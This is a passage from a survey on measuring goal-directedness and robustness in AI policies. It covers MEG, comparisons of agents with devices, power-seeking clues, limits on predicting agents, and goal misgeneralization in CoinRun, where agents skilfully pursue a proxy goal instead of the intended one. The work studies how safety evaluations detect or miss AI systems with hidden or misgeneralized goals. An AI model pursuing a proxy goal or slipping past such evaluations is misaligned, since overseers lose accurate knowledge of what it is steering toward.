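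Bostock suspects ordinary bias from the training data. If a model steers strongly toward 0 and 4, the data for its continued training is mostly 0s and 4s, so it may learn to predict them after any history, including one with a forced response. The forced outcomes then look more predictable than they are, which shrinks the difference between the two entropies. If this explanation is right, the estimates are least reliable for the models that optimize most, which is a serious problem for any safety test that relies on them. The effect on such a test would be much the same as if the model were deceptive, though no deception is involved. Bostock guesses that systems with a separate model of the world might be less biased, but did not test this.

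### Obstacles to using the method on larger systems

Entropy doesn't depend on which outcomes anyone wants. A model that always produces a 3, which no condition rewarded, scores 2.08 nats, the same as one that always produces a 0. The predicted value has the same limitation. In the second condition, success rates of 15% and 85% both give 0.27 nats, because avoiding the reward takes as much steering as pursuing it. Interpreting the score therefore also requires the success rate.

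The list of outcomes also affects the result. If we record only success or failure for the model that produces 2s and 3s, its impact equals the minimum, with no excess, because the record no longer shows which rewarded number it favoured. Measured optimization also falls from 1.66 to 0.14 nats. A more detailed list captures more of a policy's side effects, but also more variation that nobody cares about.

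With eight outcomes, counting how often each number appears is a simpler way to discover that a model favours 0 and 4. A single figure for the excess would be more useful where there are too many outcomes to inspect, but entropy is hard to estimate in those cases. Two hundred samples are enough for eight outcomes but far too few for a million. The formulas for predicted optimization and minimum impact also apply only to tasks with a clear division between success and failure. If the task is to maximize some quantity, Bostock has no simple formula for either, and suggests breaking the task into a series of success-or-failure tasks.

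The method is also harder to apply to agents that act over many steps. *Briefly Extending Differential Optimization to Distributions* notes that it can't handle an agent with several separate sets of inputs and effects, because there is no single point at which to split the past. We avoided this on the nine-square board by treating the whole list of moves as one response. For a language model agent that reads a file, runs a command and reacts to the result, we would have to decide which of its responses to force and when to let it react again.

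Bostock also formulated versions of both measures using derivatives, intending to apply them to the activations inside a network. The version for impact is speculative and untested. The computation required may grow at least as fast as the fifth power of the network's width, which is about 10¹⁸ for a width of 4,000.

The evidence for the method so far comes from one researcher and from models with fewer than half a million parameters. Bostock had no specific plans to apply it to more complex systems, citing limited experience with machine learning. The transformer study is the newest of the five posts in the collection.

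## Measuring goal-directedness when the goal is a hypothesis

Bostock's method scores a policy's steering first and then tries to identify the goal. We can also start by guessing a goal, then measure how much the guess helps predict what the policy does. This turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. The most fully developed version is maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which MacDermott and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024.

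### Predicting actions from a goal

A goal alone doesn't predict much, because agents differ in skill. "The mouse wants the cheese" could describe a mouse that reaches it every time or one that reaches it six times in ten. MEG therefore covers every attainable level of expected utility.

1. For each level, construct the most random policy that attains it, meaning the one with the highest entropy.
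2. Among these policies, find the one that best predicts the observed actions, by giving them the highest average log probability.
3. Subtract the average log probability that a uniform guess gives to the same actions.

The policies in step 1 are as random as possible so that they assume nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its level of success. In symbols, the score of a policy π for a utility function U is

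MEG(π, U) = max over m of E[Σ (ln m(action) − ln(1/k))]

where m ranges over the policies from step 1, k is the number of available actions, the sum covers every decision, and E is the average over what happens when π acts.

The mouse from earlier sees cheese on its left or right and runs toward it with probability 0.8. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Each policy in step 1 runs toward the cheese with some fixed probability, and the best predictor uses probability 0.8. That predictor's average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats, the same as under the split-history formula. A mouse that always gets the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

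### The algorithm for a known goal

For a single decision, the policies in step 1 choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the choice is uniform, and as β grows the policy chooses the best action more reliably. The 80% mouse corresponds to β = ln 2, or about 0.69.

With several decisions, an action's value also depends on what the agent will do later. Soft value iteration, a method from Brian Ziebart's work, handles this by working backwards from the last decision. The value of an action is its immediate utility plus the expected value of the situation it leads to. The value of a situation is (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ), where Q is the value of each action available there. For positive β, this is slightly more than the value of the best action, and the gap grows when several actions are nearly as good. The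 model policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ).

To find the best β, the algorithm raises it when the observed policy has a higher expected utility than the model and lowers it when the policy's is lower. Each change is proportional to the difference. The 80% mouse has an expected utility of 0.6, so starting at β = 0 with a step size of 1, β goes to 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68, approaching 0.69. The search can't get stuck at a local maximum below the best value, because predictive accuracy is a concave function of β. For a perfect mouse, β grows forever, and the score approaches 0.69 without reaching it.

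The only information the algorithm uses about the observed policy is its expected utility. The expected sum of the log probabilities that a model gives to the policy's actions is β times the policy's expected utility, minus a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. Two policies with the same expected utility therefore get the same known-goal score, even if they behave differently. The score equals the entropy of acting at random minus the entropy of the most random policy that has the same expected utility, so it is closely related to Garrabrant's least disturbance, with random action as the default and the KL divergence in the reverse direction.

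### When nobody knows the goal

Someone might suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions to try. One assigns more utility to getting the cheese, one assigns more to missing it, and one assigns the same to both.

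In larger environments, a neural network represents the class of candidate goals. It maps each state to a utility, so each setting of its weights is a different goal. The algorithm adjusts the weights along with β to find the goal that makes the observed actions most predictable. This search can get stuck at a mediocre goal if no small change to the weights improves it, even when a much better goal exists. The result is therefore a lower bound on the true score.

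### Properties of the score

Changing the unit or zero of utility doesn't affect MEG. A common shortcut in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, is to fix β at 1 and put the utility function directly into the exponential formula. A perfect mouse then gets an average log probability of −0.13, which rises to −0.018 if we double all the utilities. For the 80% mouse, the same doubling lowers the average from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than a coin toss would score. With MEG, β halves when the utilities double, so the 80% mouse's score stays at 0.19.

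The score is 0 for a uniformly random policy and for any goal that the policy cannot affect. The maximum is the sum of ln k over all decisions, which a policy reaches if it is the only optimal policy. With four possible moves (k = 4), this is 1.39 nats per decision, so the maximum is 13.9 nats for a 10-move task and 139 for a 100-move task. Longer tasks can provide more evidence of a goal, so scores from tasks of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

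As in the split-history method, a policy that avoids a goal perfectly scores as high as one that attains it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, with β going to minus infinity. This makes sense for testing whether the mouse's record with cheese could be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could make the score negative whenever a policy does worse than random, but use the unsigned version for simplicity. A safety evaluator should add the sign, since a system that reliably prevents an outcome is very different from one that reliably causes it.

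They also prove a theorem about intermediate goals. Suppose an animal's actions affect whether it eats next week only through how much food it has stored by tomorrow night. If we allow any utility function over each variable, the animal's score for the store must be at least as high as its score for next week's meals. This is because we can give each amount of stored food the average utility of the meals it leads to. Every policy then has the same expected utility under either goal, so we can make any prediction from a goal about the store that we could make from the goal of eating.

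The theorem lets an evaluator find evidence of a goal without waiting for distant outcomes. However, it also means the evaluator can't use MEG to tell whether the animal wants stored food for its own sake. The theorem applies only if the intermediate variable captures every way the actions affect the later outcome. If the animal could also get next week's meals by making friends, it could score low for the store and high for the meals.

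### Two experiments beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, the windy four-by-ten grid described earlier. In the first experiment, policies deviated at random a fraction ε of the time and otherwise took the optimal action. The network for the unknown goal had one hidden layer of 256 units.

| ε | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
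| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall almost to 0, as they should, because a policy that moves more randomly looks less like it is pursuing any goal. The gap between the columns is harder to explain. A fully optimal policy for a single goal square had a known-goal score of 37.8 in the second experiment, so deviating one time in ten seems to remove 94% of the score. Since that score depends only on expected utility, a policy that acts optimally nine times in ten would have to get no more reward than a nearly random one. Random moves next to a cliff can lose a lot of reward, but the drop still seems surprisingly large, and the paper doesn't explain it.

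The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three and four.

| Goal squares | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A mouse that always takes the first of four tunnels shows why the columns differ. If the goal is to reach the first tunnel, its score is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If either of the first two tunnels counts as success, the most random successful policy chooses between them equally, and the score drops to 0.69. With three acceptable tunnels it is 0.29. The mouse behaves the same way in each case, but its success is weaker evidence that it was trying when more policies succeed. If we don't fix the goal in advance, the narrow goal "first tunnel" is always available as an explanation, so the unknown-goal score stays at 1.39.

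In CliffWorld, the optimal policy also headed for the nearest goal squares even when others would have sufficed, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than the real reward did. Maps of where the policies spent their time confirmed this for one and four squares.

MacDermott and colleagues say the known-goal score falls as the task gets easier, but it rises from 16.8 to 18.9 at four squares. With one square, the unknown-goal score is slightly below the known-goal score, although it should be at least as high if the network can represent the real reward. This fits the warning that the algorithm finds only a lower bound.

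### Goals against mechanical rules

MEG compares a goal with pure chance, which is easy to beat. A toy car that drives in circles is far from random, so a utility function that favours the squares on its circuit may predict its moves quite well. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare goals with simple mechanical rules instead. In their terms, a device maps what it has sensed and done so far to its next action, while an agent chooses actions that serve a utility function. They give each hypothesis a prior probability of 1/2 and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a trajectory came from an agent.

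The test used a grid world with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could sense only what was directly in front of it and remember its last move, which gives 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion deterministic rules. An agent had one of the balloons as its goal and made the wrong move with some unknown probability. The probability of a trajectory under each hypothesis was averaged over all versions of that hypothesis. The table shows how surprising each trajectory was under the two hypotheses, in nats, so a lower figure means a better fit.

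| Trajectory | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Toward one balloon, then to another (one fixed goal) | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| The same trajectory (the goal may change) | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight route favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The slow route favours an agent even more strongly, despite 30 wasted steps, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would probably never get there. The trajectory that changes direction looks like a device if an agent must keep one goal, but strongly like an agent if goals can change occasionally. So a trajectory can be classified as a device simply because the list of agents considered was too short.

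For the random moves, the method gives a 92% probability of a device. But guessing uniformly among the four possible moves gives a surprise of 138.6 nats, which is lower than under either hypothesis. MEG would give these moves a score near 0, whereas comparing two hypotheses will favour one even when both fit poorly.

The comparison also depends on how we penalize planning. In their general version, Orseau and colleagues give more weight to devices with shorter programs. A device's program can contain a planner and a goal, so the device hypothesis can imitate any agent with a fixed penalty for the length of the planner. However much behaviour we observe, the evidence can't favour the agent hypothesis by more than that penalty. Penalizing slow programs weakens this effect, but agents aren't penalized for the time they spend planning, so nearly everything might start to look like an agent.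 Orseau and colleagues suggest offsetting this by doubling the penalty for describing a goal. This is reasonable, but it shows that the probability of agency depends partly on the observer's choice of penalties, which they readily accept.

Under this approach, a purely reactive system counts as an agent if a goal describes it more simply than its mechanism does. For example, the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo can play well without any search. A mechanical description of the network would be an enormous list of weights, but the goal description, "it wants to win at Go", is short.

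### Policies that suit sparse rewards

Both methods have to work out good behaviour for each candidate goal, which is expensive in large environments. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for a cheaper test, which asks whether a policy resembles policies that are near-optimal for many different rewards. They define three ways of generating policies, in increasing order of goal-directedness:

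- pick a policy at random
- pick a reward function at random and find a near-optimal policy for it
- do the same with a sparse reward function, which gives almost no reward outside a few states or transitions

The last method should produce more farsighted policies, because an agent has to plan several steps ahead to reach a rare reward. A policy's score is its probability under one of these methods divided by its probability under a less goal-directed one. Xu and Rivera estimate this ratio by training a classifier to predict which method produced a policy. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of policies from each method and gives a probability of 0.8 to the more goal-directed one, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

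The first test used 10,000 random environments with 10 states and 4 actions, where the agent could always choose to stay in its current state. Half of the policies were optimal for randomly chosen rewards, and the rest were random. The most useful clue for telling them apart was whether the policy stayed in place, followed by how many other states it could reach from the states it visited. Optimal policies tended to keep moving and to keep many states within reach, which earlier work had linked to seeking power.

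This result supports the method but also shows that the classifier may rely on a shortcut. It could label a policy aimless when the policy stays in a state because the reward is there. A neural network did no better than simple logistic regression, and combining the clues improved accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points.

Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on a set of school mathematics problems. Some versions learned from every token (piece of text) in a sequence, and others from only one or ten random tokens. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations could tell the versions apart. It also put versions trained on a different set of mathematics problems in the right order, so the signal carries over between datasets. It is less clear that the signal has anything to do with goals. A model that learns from one random token per sequence is still learning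 to predict text, so the classifier may have detected how much feedback each model received.

### The problem of trivial goals

All these methods need safeguards against trivial goals. A utility function that gives every outcome the same value makes every policy optimal but predicts nothing. The serious problem, described earlier, is that any deterministic policy perfectly pursues the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes.

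In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the single best policy for some choice of goal and environment. There are usually many such choices for the same policy. McGregor and colleagues therefore doubt that agents can in principle be separated from non-agents in the way that Orseau and colleagues propose.

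The result changes when only some policies are possible. In a simple version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, the driver must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember having passed the first. Always turning and never turning both fail. Turning with probability 1/2 at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, the best a driver without memory can do. Random behaviour can therefore be the best way to pursue a goal, and an evaluator who treats all randomness as a lack of purpose would underestimate how goal-directed the driver is.

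One fix is MacDermott and colleagues' rule that goals may refer to states but not to the policy's own actions. If a goal could refer to whole sequences of states, the trivial goal would often be possible again, because in a grid the sequence of squares usually reveals the moves. The rule is also awkward to apply to language models, whose actions are the text they write. Measuring a model's goal-directedness toward its own text isn't informative, so the measurer needs to choose a variable that the text affects, such as whether a program works or a user changes their mind. If the measurer leaves out the variable that the policy is steering, the score can be misleadingly low.

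The other fix is to penalize complicated goals, as Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence does by subtracting the length of the goal's description. Suppose it takes 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, to describe the goal of reaching the cheese. A perfect mouse scores 0.69 nats per run, which offsets the penalty after 20 runs. The 80% mouse needs 72 runs. A goal that only lists the exact turns never offsets its penalty.

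The penalty for long descriptions depends on the language we use to describe goals, and a policy could have a real goal that takes a long description. Excluding actions depends on which variables we choose. I think the choice of variables is easier to defend in a safety evaluation, since people usually know which outcomes worry them, but the two methods are compatible and there is little reason not to use both.

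### Objections to measuring goals from behaviour

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard raise several objections to MEG in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), some of which concern extreme cases. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse that wanders randomly does as well as any other, so it is unclear how MEG could tell whether a mouse is looking for cheese. If every path leads into a black hole, random behaviour is also a perfect way to reach it.

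In both cases MEG is 0, because all policies have the same expected utility and the best prediction is a uniform guess. Rajcic and Søgaard object that in the first case 0 is also the highest possible score, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed toward the cheese. This is true, but it is a problem only if a score of 0 means that the goal is absent. MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as the amount of evidence that the chosen variables provide, and an empty grid provides none, even if the mouse is searching it very hard.

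A more important objection is that behaviour may not show how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, any food, or to keep the cheese from other mice. In a grid with one mouse and one piece of cheese, these goals predict the same moves and get the same score. Replacing the cheese with bread could separate some of them, but would always leave finer distinctions untested. An evaluator can accept this ambiguity if the remaining candidates lead to the same behaviour wherever the system will operate, but it is hard to know that they do.

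Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that move at the same time, each with a strategy that depends on what it expects the other to do. The usual causal models don't allow this circular influence, and the game-theoretic methods that do allow it require computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. We could hold the second mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the environment. This lets us score one policy against one opponent, but the score may change once the opponent adapts.

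Goals can also be hard to find by looking inside the network. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers could do no better than chance at telling from the raw weights which task a network had learned. They argue that different networks can implement the same goal in very different ways. However, they acknowledge that the result may be due to the kind of classifier they used, and Xu and Rivera's classifier read activations instead of weights. The experiment does not show that goals are absent from the weights.

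Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and a way of modelling it, not a property of the system alone. MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this, since they define their measure relative to a choice of variables. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using such scores as practical tools, as long as people state the assumptions. They would rather watch how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations with many agents, but admit that these may go out of date as people find new uses for AI.

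### Same goal, different beliefs

We may be unable to predict what a policy will do next even if we have correctly identified its goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an observer who knows an AI's goal and has seen the effects of all its possible actions. They assume that the AI acts optimally according to an internal model of the world that correctly predicts the effect of each action in the conditions seen so far.

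In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments with the goal of helping as many patients as possible recover. Doctors then plan to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to a certain level. Of every 100 patients in the original data, 40 had that level naturally. Treatment 1 would help all 40, and treatment 0 would help 20 of them. The data also show how the other 60 respond at their own blood pressure, but not how they would respond if a drug changed it.

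| Patients helped per 100 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original conditions, either model | 40 | 60 |
| With the second drug, first model | 20 | 80 |
| With the second drug, second model | 80 | 40 |

Both models match all the original data. The AI would choose treatment 1 if it had learned the first model and treatment 0 if it had learned the second, and we can't tell from its past behaviour which one it learned.

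The observer can rule out treatment 0 only if treatment 1 is certain to be better even when all 60 unseen cases favour treatment 0. Treatment 0 could then have 20 + 60 = 80 successes, while treatment 1 has only 40 certain successes, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can't do better than this kind of worst-case comparison when a known intervention fixes a variable. If the observer knows that something will change but not how, they can never rule out any action, whatever the past behaviour was.

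The limits are wider if the AI has learned a substitute for the intended goal. Suppose the AI's own idea of health agrees with the real health marker in at least 90% of the cases where the marker is good. Treatment 1 could then be worse than treatment 0 by up to 64 patients per 100 in the AI's estimation, compared with 40 when the goals are identical. If nothing links the two goals, the limit is 100, and the observer can't infer anything about the choice from past behaviour.

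These are worst-case results, which allow for every model that fits the data. Training may favour some of these models, perhaps the simpler ones, so predictions could be much better in practice. But an evaluator who relies on this needs evidence about which models training favours, and a goal-directedness score doesn't provide it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit of MEG. It measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations the policy encountered, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead to different parts of the environment.

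Both groups suggest looking inside the system. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply MEG to utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input, which might reveal a target that nobody thought to list. Bellot and colleagues argue for designing or inferring AI systems' world models. They also prove that observing competent behaviour in several environments can narrow the range of possible actions. In the medical case, a trial that gave the second drug to a random sample of patients would show how the other 60 respond, and an AI that had learned from it would have only one sensible choice.

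## Measuring robustness across starting states and perturbations

A goal score such as MEG describes how a policy acts in the situations it encounters. To find out whether the policy still steers toward the goal in other situations, a measurer has to start it from a different state, interfere while it is running, or change its environment. The basic test has five steps.

1. Fix the target set and a time limit before the first run.
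2. Choose a distribution of starting states.
3. Run the policy from a sample of these states and record which runs reach the target in time.
4. Repeat the runs with a perturbation partway through.
5. Report the fraction of runs that reached the target, the success rate from the worst starting state, and the recovery rate, which is the share of successful runs that still succeed when perturbed.

On the nine-square board, policy B reaches the goal in the top right only if it starts in the bottom row or the right-hand column. These are five of the nine squares, so its success rate is 56% and its worst case is 0%. To measure recovery, we can take its run from the bottom left and push the agent one square in a random direction after the first, second or third move. A push into the outer wall does nothing. This gives 12 equally likely cases. In two of them the push sends the agent to the centre,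 and policy B then walks to the left wall and stays there. It reaches the goal in the other ten, so the recovery rate is 83%.

The recovery rate is higher than the success rate because a small push usually leaves the agent on its route. If each push sent the agent to a random square, the recovery rate would equal the success rate, 56%. The recovery rate also depends on the time limit. Policy A recovers in all 12 cases if it has eight moves in total. If it has only four, the number an undisturbed run needs, it recovers in eight cases, because it has no time to make up for a push away from the goal.

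A list of the successful starting squares already predicts what happens after pushes like these, but not what happens after someone adds a wall. The list can also mislead if the policy has memory, because the policy may act differently on a square it was pushed to than on the same square at the start of a run.

### The target set and the mix of starting states

Policies B and C in the eight-room building had almost equal averages in bits. C always reaches the second-best room, while B reaches the best room from half of the starts and a random one from the rest. Their scores on the robustness test differ clearly, but which policy scores higher depends on the target set.

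| | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|
| Average bits | 2.04 | 2 |
| Reaches one of the two best rooms | 62.5% | 100% |
| The same, from the worst starting state | 25% | 100% |
| Reaches the best room | 56.25% | 0% |

The measurer therefore has to choose the target set before looking at the results. Otherwise, they could pick a set that makes either policy look like the robust one.

The distribution of starting states can change the result just as much. Suppose a policy succeeds 95% of the time from common starting states and 10% of the time from rare ones. If rare starts make up a tenth of the sample, the overall success rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 10% = 86.5%. If they make up half, it is 52.5%. The first figure describes ordinary use if a tenth of real starts are rare, while the second gives more weight to unfamiliar conditions, where people know least about the policy. Reporting the 95%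 and the 10% separately lets readers calculate the average for whatever mix they expect.

### Random samples and deliberate searches

Suppose a policy reaches the target in all of 100 independent runs. A policy with a true failure rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of doing this, since 0.97^100 is about 0.05. The 100 runs therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. In general, n runs without a failure rule out rates above about 3/n at that confidence level. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

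This limit applies only to the average over the distribution that the starting states came from, not to the worst case. If the policy always fails from one start in every 10,000, 100 random starts have a 1% chance of including a bad one, and 3,000 have only a 26% chance.

On a small board, we can test the policy from every square. When there are too many starting states for that, a program can search for bad ones, for example by repeatedly altering a start in whatever way makes the policy do worse. If "worse" means a lower success rate, the search will find starts from which no policy could succeed, such as one with the agent walled into a corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) instead uses regret, the gap between the policy's expected reward and the best that any policy could get in the same situation. An impossible start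 has a regret of 0, so a search for high regret won't favor it.

Finding one bad starting state shows that the worst case is bad, though it doesn't show how often such states occur. If a search finds no bad states, that is weaker evidence that the worst case is good, because a better search might have found one.

### Robustness in the Game of Life

Several proposals try to define robustness more precisely, and two of them use Conway's Game of Life as a test case. The game takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. Some patterns behave in complicated ways under these rules. A glider is a pattern of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid, and a glider gun produces a steady stream of gliders.

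In the post *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Alex Altair considers a single successful run, with the system, ordering of outcomes, starting state and time span all fixed, and asks how much of the starting state could change before the optimization stops being impressive. For a glider gun on an otherwise empty Game of Life board, he proposes flipping each cell in turn, running the game for 1,000 steps after each flip, and counting the gliders. A chart of the losses would show how gracefully the gun's performance degrades. He expected most flips either to make no difference or to leave almost no gliders, but he hadn't run the test.

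Cells have only two values, but positions and speeds vary continuously. For these, Altair considers measuring how steeply the optimization changes as each quantity changes slightly, then combining the slopes into one number, the size of the gradient. He isn't satisfied with this, partly because the slopes have different units. Since we care about robustness because we are uncertain about what will happen, he prefers to put a probability distribution over starting states and report the average and spread of the resulting optimization, which is close to the five-step test. The gradient also covers only tiny changes. For a marble in a bowl, the gradient of the final position is zero whether the marble starts in the middle or a millimetre from the rim.

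Altair suggests that the same test could locate an optimizer. If changing certain cells destroys the optimization, we can reasonably say that the optimizer is in those cells. But a flipped cell in an empty area might start a pattern that later crashes into the gun, and we wouldn't call that area part of the gun. Some optimizers also have no particular location. Life on Earth is an example, because it would eventually refill any one square mile of the surface that was destroyed.

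Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar give an all-or-nothing definition of robustness in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021). They call everything on the board around a pattern its context. A pattern is robust for a property within a set of contexts if the board eventually has that property when the pattern starts in any context in the set. For example, an eater, which can absorb a glider and remain intact, is robust for the property "nothing is left but the eater" within contexts that contain only gliders heading toward it.

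Under this definition, perturbations are part of the starting board. A glider that will hit the pattern after 50 steps is already on the board at step 0, so no outside interference is needed. Krakovna and Kumar accept that this approach probably can't represent every outside interference.

Under this definition, a pattern's basin for a given property is the largest set of contexts in which it achieves that property. If we fix the contexts instead, the smallest property that the pattern always achieves is a candidate for what it is optimizing. But "largest" and "smallest" require a measure of size, and Krakovna and Kumar haven't settled on one. They consider counting boards, counting live cells, and using the length of the shortest description.

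They also had to withdraw the empty board as an example. They had classed it as an optimizing system because a few stray live cells placed on it soon die out, but the same is true of the empty space around any finite pattern, so every finite pattern would count. Requiring success in every context is also too strict for most learned policies. It rules out a policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time along with one that never succeeds, so a success rate is usually more informative.

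### Allowing for difficulty

Krakovna and Kumar compare the eater to a ball in a valley, one of the weak optimizing systems in Flint's essay. A robustness score doesn't measure how much a system improves on the default outcome. For example, a marble in a bowl has a success rate, worst case and recovery rate of 100%, which few learned policies could match, but reaching the bottom counts as 0 bits of optimization if the default is how marbles normally behave in bowls.

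Policy A on the nine-square board also succeeds from every start, but its task is harder. An agent that moves at random has only a 19% chance of reaching the top right within four moves, averaged over the other eight squares. Against that default, policy A's successes count for an average of 2.9 bits. A system can also score many bits per success with little robustness. If a safe has a million combinations and a robot can open it only when the dial starts in one exact position, each success counts for about 20 bits, but the robot fails from every other position.

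Adam Shimi's *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* combines robustness and difficulty in a single number, the generalization factor. This is an average score over a list of environments and, within each, every starting state from which the goal is reachable. To score a starting state, we take 1 if the policy reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, then subtract a measure of how trivial the goal is from there. Shimi bases triviality on how long a randomly moving agent needs to reach the goal with some chosen probability. He doesn't base it on whether the agent ever reaches the goal, because in a small environment it nearly always does. He leaves part of the triviality measure open, saying that he doesn't yet know how to choose it or justify the choice.

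A simplified version measures triviality by the random agent's success rate within four moves. Policy A scores 1 − 0.19 = 0.81. Policy B reaches the goal from four of the eight squares, so it scores 0.5 − 0.19 = 0.31. The marble scores 1 − 1 = 0. Starts from which the goal is unreachable are excluded, so failing from them doesn't lower a policy's score.

A commenter objected that Shimi's formulas, including those for efficiency and for how well a goal explains behaviour, are arbitrary. The commenter argued that if several formulas capture an idea equally well, nobody has understood the idea well enough to quantify it, and the numbers are stand-ins that will fail once someone optimizes for them. Shimi later agreed. The generalization factor has this problem because it subtracts triviality when it could equally well divide by it. Suppose one policy succeeds 100% of the time at a task where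 random moves succeed 50% of the time, and another succeeds 55% of the time where random moves succeed 5%. Both score 0.5 by subtraction, but by division the first scores 2 and the second 11. Reporting the policy's success rate alongside the random agent's avoids the choice and loses no information.

### Retargetability

Krakovna and Kumar also define retargetability, another idea from Flint's essay. A pattern is retargetable for a set of possible goals if, within a fixed set of contexts, a small change to the pattern can make it robust for any one of those goals. For example, a glider gun can send gliders into any quarter of the board if someone rotates it. A pattern that works as a general-purpose computer can produce many different outputs, depending on its input tape.

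To measure this for a policy, we can list the possible targets, make the smallest change that should redirect the policy to each one, and run the robustness test on every altered version. We can then report how many targets the policy can take on, how large the changes are, and how reliably it reaches each target afterwards.

On the board, we can send policy C to any of the nine squares by moving the goal marker, which policy A ignores. We can retarget policy A by editing its rule, which is to move right if possible and otherwise up. Changing "right" to "left" sends it to the top left corner from every square, and one or two such changes can send it to any corner other than its original one, the top right. Anyone measuring retargetability therefore has to state whether they are changing the environment or the policy itself. In a neural network, the equivalent of changing one word may be hard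 to find, even if it exists.

Krakovna and Kumar suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict, because whatever can redirect a system on purpose can also redirect it by accident. A fake goal marker would send policy C to the wrong square but wouldn't affect policy A. Someone can retarget a thermostat by turning its dial, but a fault that makes its thermometer read two degrees too low also retargets it, leaving the room two degrees too warm. How strong the conflict is in general remains an open question.

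### The coin at the end of the level

A learned policy may keep its skill in new conditions without keeping the goal its designers intended. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021; published at ICML 2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels and rewarded them only for getting the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, during training, but at a random reachable spot in the test levels.

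The agents still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin on the way. This is goal misgeneralization, which Langosco and colleagues distinguish from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

A success rate can easily hide this kind of failure. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that moved or jumped right at random collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it had partly learned to pursue the coin. The gap of 3.6 percentage points is too large to be chance with so many levels, but Armstrong and colleagues attribute it to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level they watched, the agent kept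 jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

It is less clear whether the coin had any influence at all. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than they estimated an agent that couldn't see it would. But *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) reports signs that the internal state of an agent trained on CoinRun didn't represent the coin at all. If so, the agent never learned to notice the coin, because going right was enough in training, and it didn't reach the end of the level out of a preference for it over the coin. This would also limit methods that use the agent's internal state to decide when it should ask a supervisor for help, since they can't respond to an object that the state doesn't represent. Trinh and Nguyen tested such methods in unfamiliar situations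 and found that the agent asked for help only after it had made mistakes.

Goal misgeneralization became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the original result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level. A larger change was needed in another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, where a mouse learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

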